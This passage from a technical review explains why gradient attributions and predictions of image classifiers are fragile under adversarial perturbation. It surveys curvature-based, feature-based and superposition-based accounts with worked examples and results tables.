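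Srinivas and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with the letter "A" as the distractor above or below an MNIST digit. They added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary ResNet18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. This is their only test that separates the signal manifold from the data manifold. The test is easy because the letter never varies and carries no information about the digit. A background that shares its lighting with the object would be a harder test.

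### Later work

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that use a classifier's gradients to reconstruct what its classes look like. More robust models generally had more recognisable structure in these gradients, as the manifold account predicts. This structure can also help an attacker, and the paper cites earlier evidence that models are easier to invert when their loss gradients align with the manifold of the attacker's image generator. That manifold depends on the generator, while the signal manifold depends on the data and the task, so the evidence bears only indirectly on the hypotheses of Srinivas and colleagues.

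*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) seems less favourable to this view. It takes a model's "perceptual manifold", the set of inputs that the model classifies as a given class, and compares the directions in which this set varies most with the directions that account for 90% of the variance in natural images. For ordinary models, the overlap was about chance level. It rose with robustness, but even the most robust models were only slightly above chance.

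Low overlap is still consistent with the manifold account. A model with a perfectly tangent gradient does not respond to normal perturbations, so the set of inputs it accepts can extend far in the normal directions. In the linear example, the inputs for which the model's score 4x₁ + 3x₂ is between 4 and 6 form a strip that is 0.4 wide along the line of data and infinitely long perpendicular to it. This set therefore varies most in the direction normal to the data, even though the gradient is exactly tangent.

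## The view that the curvature of the network's function decides

An attribution can be fragile even if the gradient is tangent to the data manifold, as in the first section's example of f(x) = 100x₁x₂ on a flat manifold. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues explained fragile attributions by how sharply the network's function bends, without reference to the data.

### Moving along a level set

Their attack changes the attribution while holding the network's output constant. If the output for the predicted class is g(x) = c, the perturbed input therefore lies on the same level set, g = c. A small step u along this set leaves the output unchanged, so ∇g·u = 0 and the gradient is perpendicular to the set. The attribution can therefore change completely within a short distance along the set only if the set bends sharply.

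A level set depends on the network, so retraining changes it but leaves the data manifold where it is. For a standard ImageNet photograph, the level set has 150,527 dimensions, one fewer than the input space, while the data manifold has perhaps 25 to 40. The gradient is always perpendicular to the level set, whatever angle it makes with the data manifold.

Dombrowski and colleagues work with the gradient scaled to length one, n(x) = ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖, since scaling doesn't change the relative importance of the pixels. Let u be a direction of length one along the level set and H the Hessian of g. The curvature of the level set in this direction is, up to its sign,

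$$\frac{u^\top H u}{\|\nabla g\|}$$

The principal curvatures are the values of this expression in D − 1 perpendicular directions, chosen so that a step along any one of them turns n only towards or away from that direction.

For example, the level sets of g(x) = x₁² + x₂² are circles. On the circle of radius R, the second derivative in every direction is 2 and the gradient has length 2R, so the curvature is 1/R. A step of length 0.1 along a circle of radius 0.1 turns the gradient by 57°. The same step along a circle of radius 10 turns it by about half a degree.

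### The bound

Networks with rectified linear units are piecewise linear, so their level sets consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the gradient of such a network is constant on each piece, so a small step across a kink can change the attribution abruptly while the output barely changes. They add that the change in attribution can be arbitrarily large, but it is bounded for any given network, which has finitely many pieces and therefore finitely many gradients.

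To get a finite curvature, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus function, which rounds off the kink:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

Its second derivative is never more than β/4. A large β gives a sharp bend close to that of the ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle one. For two points p and p₀ on the same level set, their Theorem 1 states that

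$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta C\;d(p,p_0)$$

Here λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood. The geodesic distance d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path along the level set between p and p₀.

Each short step of length s along this path turns n by at most |λ_max|s, and adding up these bounds gives the first inequality. For the second, the chain rule gives the Hessian in terms of the weights and the softplus derivatives, so ‖H‖ ≤ βC̃, where C̃ depends only on the weights. If the gradient has norm at least c throughout the neighbourhood, dividing by that norm gives a curvature of at most βC̃/c, so C = C̃/c.

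If an attacker changes each of the 150,528 pixel values of an ImageNet photograph by 1/255, one brightness step, the perturbation has length √150,528/255, or about 1.5. If the path along the level set is about as long and the attribution turns by a right angle, n changes by √2. By the bound, the largest curvature must then be at least 0.93. This is a radius of about 1.1, in a space of valid images that measures 388 from corner to corner. If the largest curvature were 0.01, the attribution would turn by less than one degree along the same path.

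The theorem also assumes that the part of the level set inside the neighbourhood is connected. Without this assumption, an attribution can be fragile even if the level sets are flat. For example, the function f(x) = sin(100x₁) in the plane equals 0.5 on the lines x₁ = 0.0052 and x₁ = 0.0262, which both have zero curvature. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 87 on the first line and −87 on the second, so a step of 0.021 between them reverses the attribution and leaves the output unchanged. An attacker only needs the output to match at the end of the step, so a level set's own curvature doesn't capture every way a gradient can change.

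### Attacks that keep the output constant

In their main experiment, Dombrowski and colleagues attacked VGG-16, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each run they drew two images at random from the test set. They computed the attribution of one image and used it as the target hᵗ, then perturbed the other image to minimise

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|^2$$

where h is the attribution and g the vector of all class outputs. Minimising this by gradient descent requires the derivative of the attribution, which for a ReLU network is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it doesn't exist. They therefore ran the attack on a softplus copy of the network, usually raising β from 10 to 100 along the way, and tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

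They did this for 100 images with each of six attribution methods: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, and pattern attribution multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data. With every method, the perturbed image's attribution closely resembled the target, and the image looked nearly unchanged. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. The attack worked about as well on three other architectures and also succeeded on CIFAR-10.

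The output stayed constant, so a change in the network's classification of the image can't explain the change in the attribution. However, the theorem covers only the gradient, and Dombrowski and colleagues leave its extension to propagation methods as future work. They also infer the curvature of VGG-16 from the success of the attack instead of measuring it directly. This is reasonable, since a large change in the gradient over a short distance requires a large second derivative somewhere along the way. But the same inference would hold for any function, so the success of the attack can't test the theory against a rival.

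### Smoothing the kinks

A better test is to change the curvature and see whether the attributions become harder to manipulate. The bound suggests doing this by lowering β. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the trained network for predictions but compute its attributions from a copy with softplus functions in place of the ReLUs. They call this β-smoothing and recommend a β of about 1. Unlike projecting attributions onto the tangent space, it doesn't require an estimate of the data manifold.

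Lowering β moved the attributions of manipulated images away from the attacker's target and back towards the original attributions. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed attribution directly, but such attacks worked much less well than attacks on the unsmoothed methods.

SmoothGrad gave similar protection. For a single neuron, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are the same. Let g(x) = relu(wᵀx). The gradient is w if wᵀx is positive and zero if it's negative. Averaged over noisy inputs x − ε, it becomes w times the probability that wᵀ(x − ε) is positive. Suppose the noise along w has the density

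$$p_\beta(\epsilon)=\frac{\beta}{\left(e^{\beta\epsilon/2}+e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\right)^2}$$

which is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.7/β. The probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−βwᵀx/‖w‖)), which is the derivative of a softplus with parameter β/‖w‖. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla g(x-\epsilon)\big]=\nabla\,\text{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w^\top x)$$

For example, suppose w has length one and the input moves from wᵀx = 0.1 to wᵀx = −0.1. The ReLU gradient drops from w to zero, while the smoothed gradient with β = 1 drops only from 0.525w to 0.475w.

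The proof gives each input coordinate independent noise with this density, then assumes that the noise along w has the same density. This is exactly true only if w points along a coordinate axis, but the density is so close to normal that the error should be small. The restriction to one layer matters more, because in a deep network the earlier layers distort the input noise before it reaches the later ones, while β-smoothing rounds off every layer by the same rule. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the two kinds of attribution look alike.

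β-smoothing needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy. But both methods give the gradient of a function other than the one the network uses to make its predictions. If smoothing changes that function too much, a stable attribution may no longer describe the classifier.

### Small output changes and smoother training

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, remove the requirement that the output stay constant. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in the gradient between two inputs is the integral of the Hessian along any path between them. If the Hessian's norm is at most H*, the straight path gives

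$$\|\nabla g(x+\delta)-\nabla g(x)\|\le H^*\,\|\delta\|$$

This bound also holds in the sine example, where H* is 10,000 and the step is 0.021 long. The gradient can therefore change by at most 209, and it changes by 173.

For fully connected networks, they prove a bound on the Hessian that grows with the size of the weights and with the first and second derivatives of the activation function. They therefore propose three changes to training: weight decay, softplus activations from the start, and a penalty on the squared norm of the Hessian at the training points. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimate its squared norm instead. They draw a random vector v with independent entries of variance 1 and compute ‖Hv‖², whose expected value equals the squared norm of H. A single random vector gave an average error of about 6%.

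They trained over 100 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly the gradient attributions of clean and noisy images correlated. The noise in the table below has a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian penalty | Accuracy | Correlation | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | 85.8% | 0.32 | undefined |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 0 | 88.6% | 0.45 | undefined |
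| 0 | softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 85.6% | 0.34 | 504 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 88.8% | 0.49 | 92 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | 0.000001 | 88.2% | 0.73 | 18 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | 0.01 | 82.7% | 0.90 | 0.41 |

A light Hessian penalty raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.73 and reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point. The same settings also improved the other four attribution methods tested, including relevance propagation, which rose from an already high 0.91 to 0.98. This is good evidence that reducing function curvature makes attributions more stable under noise. It doesn't show how well the networks would withstand a designed attack, because all the perturbations in this study were random.

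The Hessian norm alone doesn't predict the correlation, though. A network trained with strong weight decay (0.005) and no penalty had a norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64. One trained with a penalty of 0.000001 and no weight decay had a norm of 21 but a higher correlation, 0.73. Both had an accuracy of about 86%. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian. Dividing a function by ten divides both by ten, and the attribution map looks the same. The level-set curvature divides the Hessian by the length of the gradient, so such scaling doesn't affect it, and it is probably the better measure for attributions.

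The bound based on weights is also far too loose to predict anything. The network in the third row of the table had six layers with an average weight norm of 30. For a fully connected network of that size, the bound on the Hessian would be about 10¹⁸, while the measured value was 504. A separate theorem for ReLU networks assumes constant output and bounds the squared change in the gradient by M² times the number of kinks on the path, where M is the product of the layers' weight norms. But the gradient of such a network is never longer than M, so two gradients can't differ by more than 2M. The theorem's bound is weaker than that limit on any path with more than four kinks.

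β alone doesn't determine how smooth the network's function is. In the follow-up, Dombrowski and colleagues show that a change in β can be offset exactly by rescaling the weights and biases, which leaves the function the same. The protection therefore comes from how the network is trained with a given β. In their networks, training didn't undo the smoothing through such rescaling, since the weights stayed about the same size for different values of β.

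### From the learning rate to the curvature

A Hessian penalty slows training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue that raising the learning rate, the size of the training steps, gives a similar benefit without slowing training.

Mehrpanah and colleagues start with the curvature of the training loss as a function of the weights. Suppose the loss for a single weight θ is ½aθ², so its curvature is a. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa, so θ shrinks towards the minimum only if a < 2/η. Training with η = 0.005 can settle in a minimum with curvature up to 400, but with η = 0.5 the curvature must be below 4. Training close to this limit is called training at the edge of stability. For stochastic gradient descent with squared error, they cite a theorem by Wu and Su that limits the sum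 of the curvatures over all weights, tr(G_θ), to 2/η.

They then have to get from the weights to the input. The connection is that the network multiplies its first-layer weights by the input. Let θ₁ be the first-layer weight matrix and s the derivative of the output with respect to the product θ₁x. The derivative with respect to the weights is sxᵀ, which has length ‖s‖‖x‖. The derivative with respect to the input is θ₁ᵀs, with length at most ‖θ₁‖‖s‖. If the output is insensitive to the weights, s must be small, and then the output is insensitive to the input too:

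$$\|\nabla_x f\|^2\le\frac{\|\theta_1\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\,\|\nabla_{\theta_1}f\|^2$$

A similar inequality holds for every layer. Adding them up gives c(x)‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖∇_θf‖², where

$$c(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\|h_{l-1}(x)\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_x h_{l-1}(x)\|^2}$$

and h_{l−1} is the input to layer l. Together with the limit on tr(G_θ), this bounds the average input curvature by 2/(ηc). Proposition 1 concludes that, of two networks trained with learning rates η₁ < η₂, the one trained with η₂ has an input Hessian whose largest eigenvalue is, on average, no larger. The proposition makes three assumptions:

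- Training uses a constant learning rate and is close to a stable minimum.
- The loss has second derivatives with respect to both the weights and the inputs.
- The factor c(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even then, because the argument compares two upper limits. A limit of 400 instead of 4 allows the network trained slowly to have more curvature but doesn't require it. To address this, the proof adds the claim that the actual curvature gets closer to its limit as the learning rate rises. That claim weakens the conclusion, because the slowly trained network could be far below its high limit and have less curvature than a quickly trained network at its low limit.

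The curvature in the proof also differs slightly from the curvature in Dombrowski and colleagues' account. The input Hessian of a log-probability is the sum of a term G_x, made from the gradients of the class scores, and a term F_x, made from their second derivatives. Only F_x describes how the gradients of the scores turn. Mehrpanah and colleagues drop F_x because it vanishes as the network becomes certain of its prediction. This is reasonable for squared error, but for log-probabilities G_x vanishes just as fast. The proposition is therefore best read as a reason to expect an effect, and the case for that effect depends on the experiments.

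### The Imagenette measurements

To measure sensitivity, Mehrpanah and colleagues scale the attribution e to length one before and after an attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\left\|\frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|}-\frac{e(x+\delta)}{\|e(x+\delta)\|}\right\|-\gamma\,\|\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta)\|$$

Here ℓ is the vector of log-probabilities, and the last term penalizes changes in the output. If the attribution turns by an angle α, the first term is 2 sin(α/2), so the measure ranges from 0 to about 2. The attack takes ten steps within a radius of 1, on inputs scaled to have variance 1 in each coordinate.

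The main data set is Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. They compared training at a high learning rate with several alternatives that kept the baseline's low learning rate. Their "explicit curvature regularization" penalises the length of the gradient, so the table lists it as a gradient penalty. Sharpness-aware minimisation resembles adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the inputs. The figures after ± are the spreads they report.

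| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77 ± 3% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84 ± 3% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78 ± 2% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 ± 4% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 66% | 0.10 |
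| Smooth activations from the start | 75 ± 5% | 0.10 ± 0.21 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations after training | 10 ± 0% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 59% | 0.06 |

For ResNet50, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 improved accuracy and reduced the average sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, which corresponds to a turn of about 6° instead of 36°. The gradient penalty did about as well, but training took about four times as long. Replacing the activations of the trained ResNet50 with softplus at β = 1 made its attributions almost perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance. Dombrowski and colleagues would use such a copy only for attributions, but an attribution from a network that can no longer classify is hard to interpret.

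The spread of the sensitivities is often larger than their average. Since sensitivity can hardly fall below zero, a result like 0.10 ± 0.24 means that most images have very stable attributions and a few have very unstable ones. With 500 images per setting, the difference between 0.61 and 0.10 is far too large to be chance variation between images. But someone who relies on the attribution of one image can't be sure it's among the stable ones.

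The attack may also have missed the worst perturbations. When Mehrpanah and colleagues used random perturbations instead, the sensitivity of the ResNet50 trained at the high learning rate was 0.15, compared with 0.10 under attack. For the network smoothed after training, it was 0.13 under random perturbations and 0.00 under attack. A successful search for the worst perturbation should find a sensitivity at least as high as random perturbations of the same size produce. Mehrpanah and colleagues don't state the size of their random perturbations, so these may have been larger. The attack also can't locate the kinks in ReLU networks, because it finds its direction from second derivatives, which in these networks come only from converting scores to probabilities. The higher learning rate reduced sensitivity less under random perturbations than under attack, from 0.23 to 0.15.

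The measure doesn't hold the output constant either. With γ = 0.0001, shifting the log-probabilities by 10 adds only 0.001 to the attacker's penalty. An attack could therefore change the predicted class, so the measure partly reflects prediction robustness.

The comparison with adversarial training is weaker still. For ResNet50, Mehrpanah and colleagues limited the training perturbations to a radius of 0.0001. Even if this limit applies to each pixel value separately, the perturbations were at most 0.04 long, while the test allowed a length of 1. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the sensitivity of a smaller ResNet from 0.35 to 0.18, while the higher learning rate reduced it only to 0.24. The gradient penalty raised it to 0.57, which again suggests that a shorter gradient isn't necessarily steadier.

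Some of the supporting evidence comes from a three-layer network trained on MNIST. Higher learning rates lowered its sensitivity well before training had converged, and c(x) rose with the learning rate late in training, as the proposition assumes. In ResNet50, however, sensitivity rose again when the learning rate was too high, and beyond a certain point training diverged.

### Why attention maps behave differently

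Transformers allow another kind of attribution. In each layer, every image patch receives information from the other patches in proportion to attention weights, which a softmax function makes positive and scales to sum to 1. Attention-based attributions use these weights to score the patches. Most of them don't use derivatives of the output, so bounds on the function's curvature don't apply to them.

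Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread across patches, matters instead. With two patches and no restrictions, the weights can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the entropy can't fall below 0.5, the most extreme weights are about (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which are 0.85 apart. More generally, by their Proposition 2, an attack can change a layer's attention map less when the layer's minimum entropy is higher. High learning rates tend to enlarge the matrices that produce the attention weights, which lowers the minimum entropy and allows larger changes to the map.

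On Imagenette, the higher learning rate did make some attention maps less stable. The sensitivity of attention rollout, which traces attention through successive layers, rose from 0.12 to 0.35. The average entropy fell from 5.26 to 5.03, out of a maximum of 5.27. The sensitivity of the last layer's map alone stayed at 0.14.

They then removed the softmax, so that the weights no longer had to add up to 1. The higher learning rate now reduced the sensitivity of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17 and of the last layer's map from 0.47 to 0.33, but it raised the sensitivity of a method that combines attention with gradients from 0.73 to 1.01. The benefits appeared with only one of the activation functions they tried, and the last layer's map was still more than twice as sensitive as under softmax.

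Proposition 2 limits how far an attention map can move under any change to the input, so it doesn't determine how far the map moves under a small change. On CIFAR-10, the higher learning rate made two softmax-based attributions much more stable. The instability of the last layer's map fell from 0.91 to nearly zero, and that of the average over layers fell from 0.59 to 0.34. Yet the average entropy fell slightly, so entropy is at most part of the explanation.

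### Where the curvature comes from

The curvature view doesn't explain why ordinary training produces sharply curved functions, and this is its largest gap. The level-set bound takes the trained weights as given. The learning-rate argument explains why large steps rule out some sharp minima, but not why small steps lead to them when flatter minima also fit the data. Weight decay reduced both the weights and the Hessian in the CIFAR-10 networks, so large weights probably contribute to the curvature. But multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant makes the function steeper without changing the shape of its level sets, so the size of the weights isn't enough to explain the curvature.

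The data manifold may also matter, because the network's relation to it could be one cause of the curvature. In the dimpled manifold model, the dimples would themselves produce curved level sets. In the two-layer networks with frozen normal weights, the frozen noise makes each kink larger. On either account, curvature would still be the immediate cause of fragile attributions.

Dombrowski et al. and Mehrpanah et al. report only total curvature, or sensitivity to perturbations in any direction. To test whether the manifold is involved, one could estimate its tangent space and compare how much the gradient turns after a tangent step and after a normal step of the same length. Removing the normal part of a perturbation would protect the attribution if nearly all the turning came from normal steps, but not if tangent steps turned the gradient just as much.

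## Views that place the cause elsewhere

The off-manifold view holds that adversarial perturbations have little to do with what images show, because real images hardly vary in the directions these perturbations use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that networks are fragile because they rely on patterns that help classify real images but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

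### Predictive but brittle features

A feature, in their terms, is any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if it stays useful under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

where Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such features, since they lower the loss as well as any others.

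The main evidence is the relabelling experiment that Shamir and colleagues tried to explain with dimples. In this experiment, a new network trains only on adversarial examples labelled with their target class. Ilyas and colleagues tested the new network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with their true labels, where guessing would give 10%. It scored 63.3% when the targets were random and 43.7% when each class had one fixed target. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

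Fixed targets are the harder test because if every training picture of a cat is labeled as the same other class, a network that learns what cats look like will misclassify the cats in the test set.

A purely off-manifold account has trouble explaining why a model trained on adversarial examples with their target labels would classify unaltered data better than chance. Suppose all data lie on the line through the origin in the direction (0.8, 0.6), and the attacker moves each point by 0.1 along the normal direction n = (−0.6, 0.8), up for one target label and down for the other. A new linear model can fit these labels perfectly with the output 10n·x. But n·x is zero for every unaltered point, so this model performs at chance on the original data. In a linear model, any accuracy above chance has to come from a part of the perturbation that lies along directions in which real data vary.

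Shamir and colleagues found that the tangent part of a CIFAR10 perturbation contributed only 4% of the change in the class scores, but a new network might still learn from that part. Their dimples suggest another possible explanation, because a curved boundary can end up in the right place even if the perturbation carries no information.

Two researchers replied by questioning what the new network learns from. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh showed that with random targets, some of the accuracy can come from faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Fixed targets control for this, since the visible features then indicate the wrong class. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. He regards the relabelling result as a special case of learning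 from a model's errors. With fixed targets, though, the label depends only on the true class, so anything the new network learns about the old one must come through the perturbation.

### Adversarial examples without features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. In his picture, the gradient has a tangent part, which carries features of the target class, and a random normal part, and an ordinary attack follows both. To isolate the random part, he trained ten more networks from different starting weights. He then altered each image so that the attacked network assigned it to the target class while the other ten still gave it the original label.

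The table compares his attack with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10, first limiting the change in each pixel to 8/255, then limiting the total length of the change to 2.5. The last two rows show results from repeating the relabelling experiment with fixed targets.

| | Ordinary, pixel limit | Nakkiran, pixel limit | Ordinary, length limit | Nakkiran, length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
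| Also fools a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Retrained network, true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Retrained network, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

So nearly every image has adversarial examples close by that contain no usable features, but standard attacks mostly find ones that do. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they never claimed features were the only cause. They also argued that the standard attack must do more than leak a few features, because their retrained networks learned the brittle patterns better than the visible content. In Nakkiran's replication, that result held under the length limit (33.2% against 27.3%) but not under the pixel limit (23.7% against 40.4%).

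The tangent and normal parts in his picture are only an illustration. His method removes whatever the ten networks share, which could also include a weakness in a normal direction, as in Chen and Liu's theory of transfer.

He also objects that, under this definition, every data set has non-robust features, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that equals it on all the data. This is another form of the extension lemma of Anders and colleagues, since the two features differ only away from the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is too broad, but point out that their network generalised, which it couldn't have done from features of this kind.

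A second construction has no vulnerable directions in the data. The images are all black or all white, with a little random noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But a ResNet18 trained to 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 of these images changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so fitting the wrong labels caused the vulnerability. Normal directions can't explain it, because the pixel noise spreads the data in every direction and leaves none.

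In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) examined how common the two sorts are in practice. They first repeated the relabelling experiment, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then attacked one network and measured how much the perturbation changed the average output of four others trained from different seeds. They divided this change by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A value near zero means the perturbation exploits a quirk of one network, which they call a bug.

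On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel could change by 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. A small perturbation is often enough to exploit a bug, while attacks allowed larger perturbations mostly change shared features. Attacks that exploit bugs are also easier to undo. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the original label for 86% of adversarial examples built by Nakkiran's method, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label.

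The bugs appear to result from curvature. In example plots, the loss around them had a sharp minimum, and sharpness-aware minimisation, described in the previous section, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at length 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. If Crawford and colleagues are right, making the function smoother reduces the bugs but leaves the shared features just as easy to change, while adversarial training counters both weaknesses. Like Nakkiran's method, however, their measure would wrongly count an off-manifold weakness common to all the networks as a feature.

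### Removing the brittle features

If brittle features cause the fragility, training without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by making a replacement for each training image. They started from an unrelated image and changed it until its representation in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network nearly matched that of the training image. The result should contain only the features the robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness on the original test set.

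The effect is real but limited. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network correctly classified 42.2% of test images under attacks of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the new network's accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network's was 61.6%. Most of this gap arose because the new network had gone back to using brittle features, not because of bugs. This apparently happened because robust features are themselves built from brittle ones, so a data set can't force a network to learn them in robust form.

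### A noisy gradient that describes the network correctly

If networks use patterns that look like noise to people, as this view holds, then a noisy gradient attribution is a correct description of the network.

Ilyas and colleagues work this out for two classes that are normally distributed around μ and −μ with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its gradient is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Adversarial training leaves μ unchanged but replaces Σ with

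$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where λ gets smaller as the allowed perturbation grows.

For example, let μ = (1, 0.1), with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. Both coordinates are equally informative, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero. But a shift of 0.2 is enough to reverse the second coordinate's evidence. The ordinary gradient is (1, 10), which is 79° away from the line joining the two class means. With λ = 10, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137, the gradient becomes about (0.84, 0.73), and the angle falls to 35°. The robust gradient looks more like the difference between the classes, even though the data vary in every direction and no data manifold is involved.

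Anders and colleagues would remove the noise by projection. Ilyas and colleagues think that methods which force attributions to look sensible hide patterns the network uses, and that faithful attributions will make sense to people only if training changes. One way to choose between these views is to compare separately trained networks, which should share brittle features but not leftover noise. In Nakkiran's table, ordinary attacks transfer at rates of 52% and 83%, which suggests that a good part of the noisy gradient is shared.

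### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. Researchers who study networks' internal workings often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A layer with n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, but if most features are absent from most inputs, it can represent many more than n features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition.

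The drawback is that activating feature i by an amount a also seems to activate feature j by $a\,\langle f_i,f_j\rangle$, where the brackets are the inner product of the two directions. Usually few features are active and this interference is small enough for a negative bias to suppress. But an adversary can slightly activate many unrelated features, choosing each so that its interference pushes the same target feature.

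In their toy model, the network maps 100 input features to 20 hidden units, h = Wx, and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Suppose it stores all 100 features as unit vectors spread evenly over the 20 dimensions. Then WWᵀ = 5I, so the squared overlaps of a feature f with all 100 features, including itself, sum to fᵀWWᵀf = 5. Ignoring the bias and the ReLU, an attacker who changes each input in proportion to its feature's overlap with f can move the reconstruction of f by √5 ≈ 2.2 times the length of the perturbation, compared with 1 times without superposition.

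Gorton and Lewis intervened in both directions:

- They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and more superposition made the reconstruction easier to disrupt with a perturbation a tenth as long as the input. The exception was a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.
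- They then trained the same models adversarially. The models stored fewer features per hidden unit, and in the pair they compared in detail, the average interference was half as large.

The robust models often withstood attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the pattern of overlaps probably matters too. Varying how often features occur also changes the data, so the first intervention is more confounded than the second.

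Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used a proxy in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. They measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct a layer's activity by combining a few features from a large learned list. Reconstruction should be less accurate when superposition is heavy. At any given number of active features, the autoencoder reconstructed activity from the more robust networks more accurately. Attacks also activated more features. In the network's last stage, a many-step attack raised the average number from 126 on clean images to 351, though a one-step attack barely changed it (128).

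These findings fit the hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations. Adversarial training could make a network drop brittle features, as Ilyas and colleagues suppose. Superposition would then fall as a side effect, because the network would have fewer features to store.

Superposition is also compatible with the off-manifold view. If each of the 100 toy features is present 10% of the time, a typical input has about ten active features and lies on a ten-dimensional piece of the input space. An attack that slightly activates the other 90 moves the input off that piece, to a combination of features that almost never occurs in the data. The remedy would differ, because a network with enough neurons could avoid interference between features without any change to the data.

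On this account, the gradient for one class would contain faint traces of many unrelated features, which would look like noise. Less superposition would give a cleaner gradient. Attributions should also be unstable wherever an attack pushes features past the bias that normally suppresses them, because each of those features adds a new term to the gradient. These remain predictions, because Gorton and Lewis didn't measure attributions.

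### High-dimensional geometry alone

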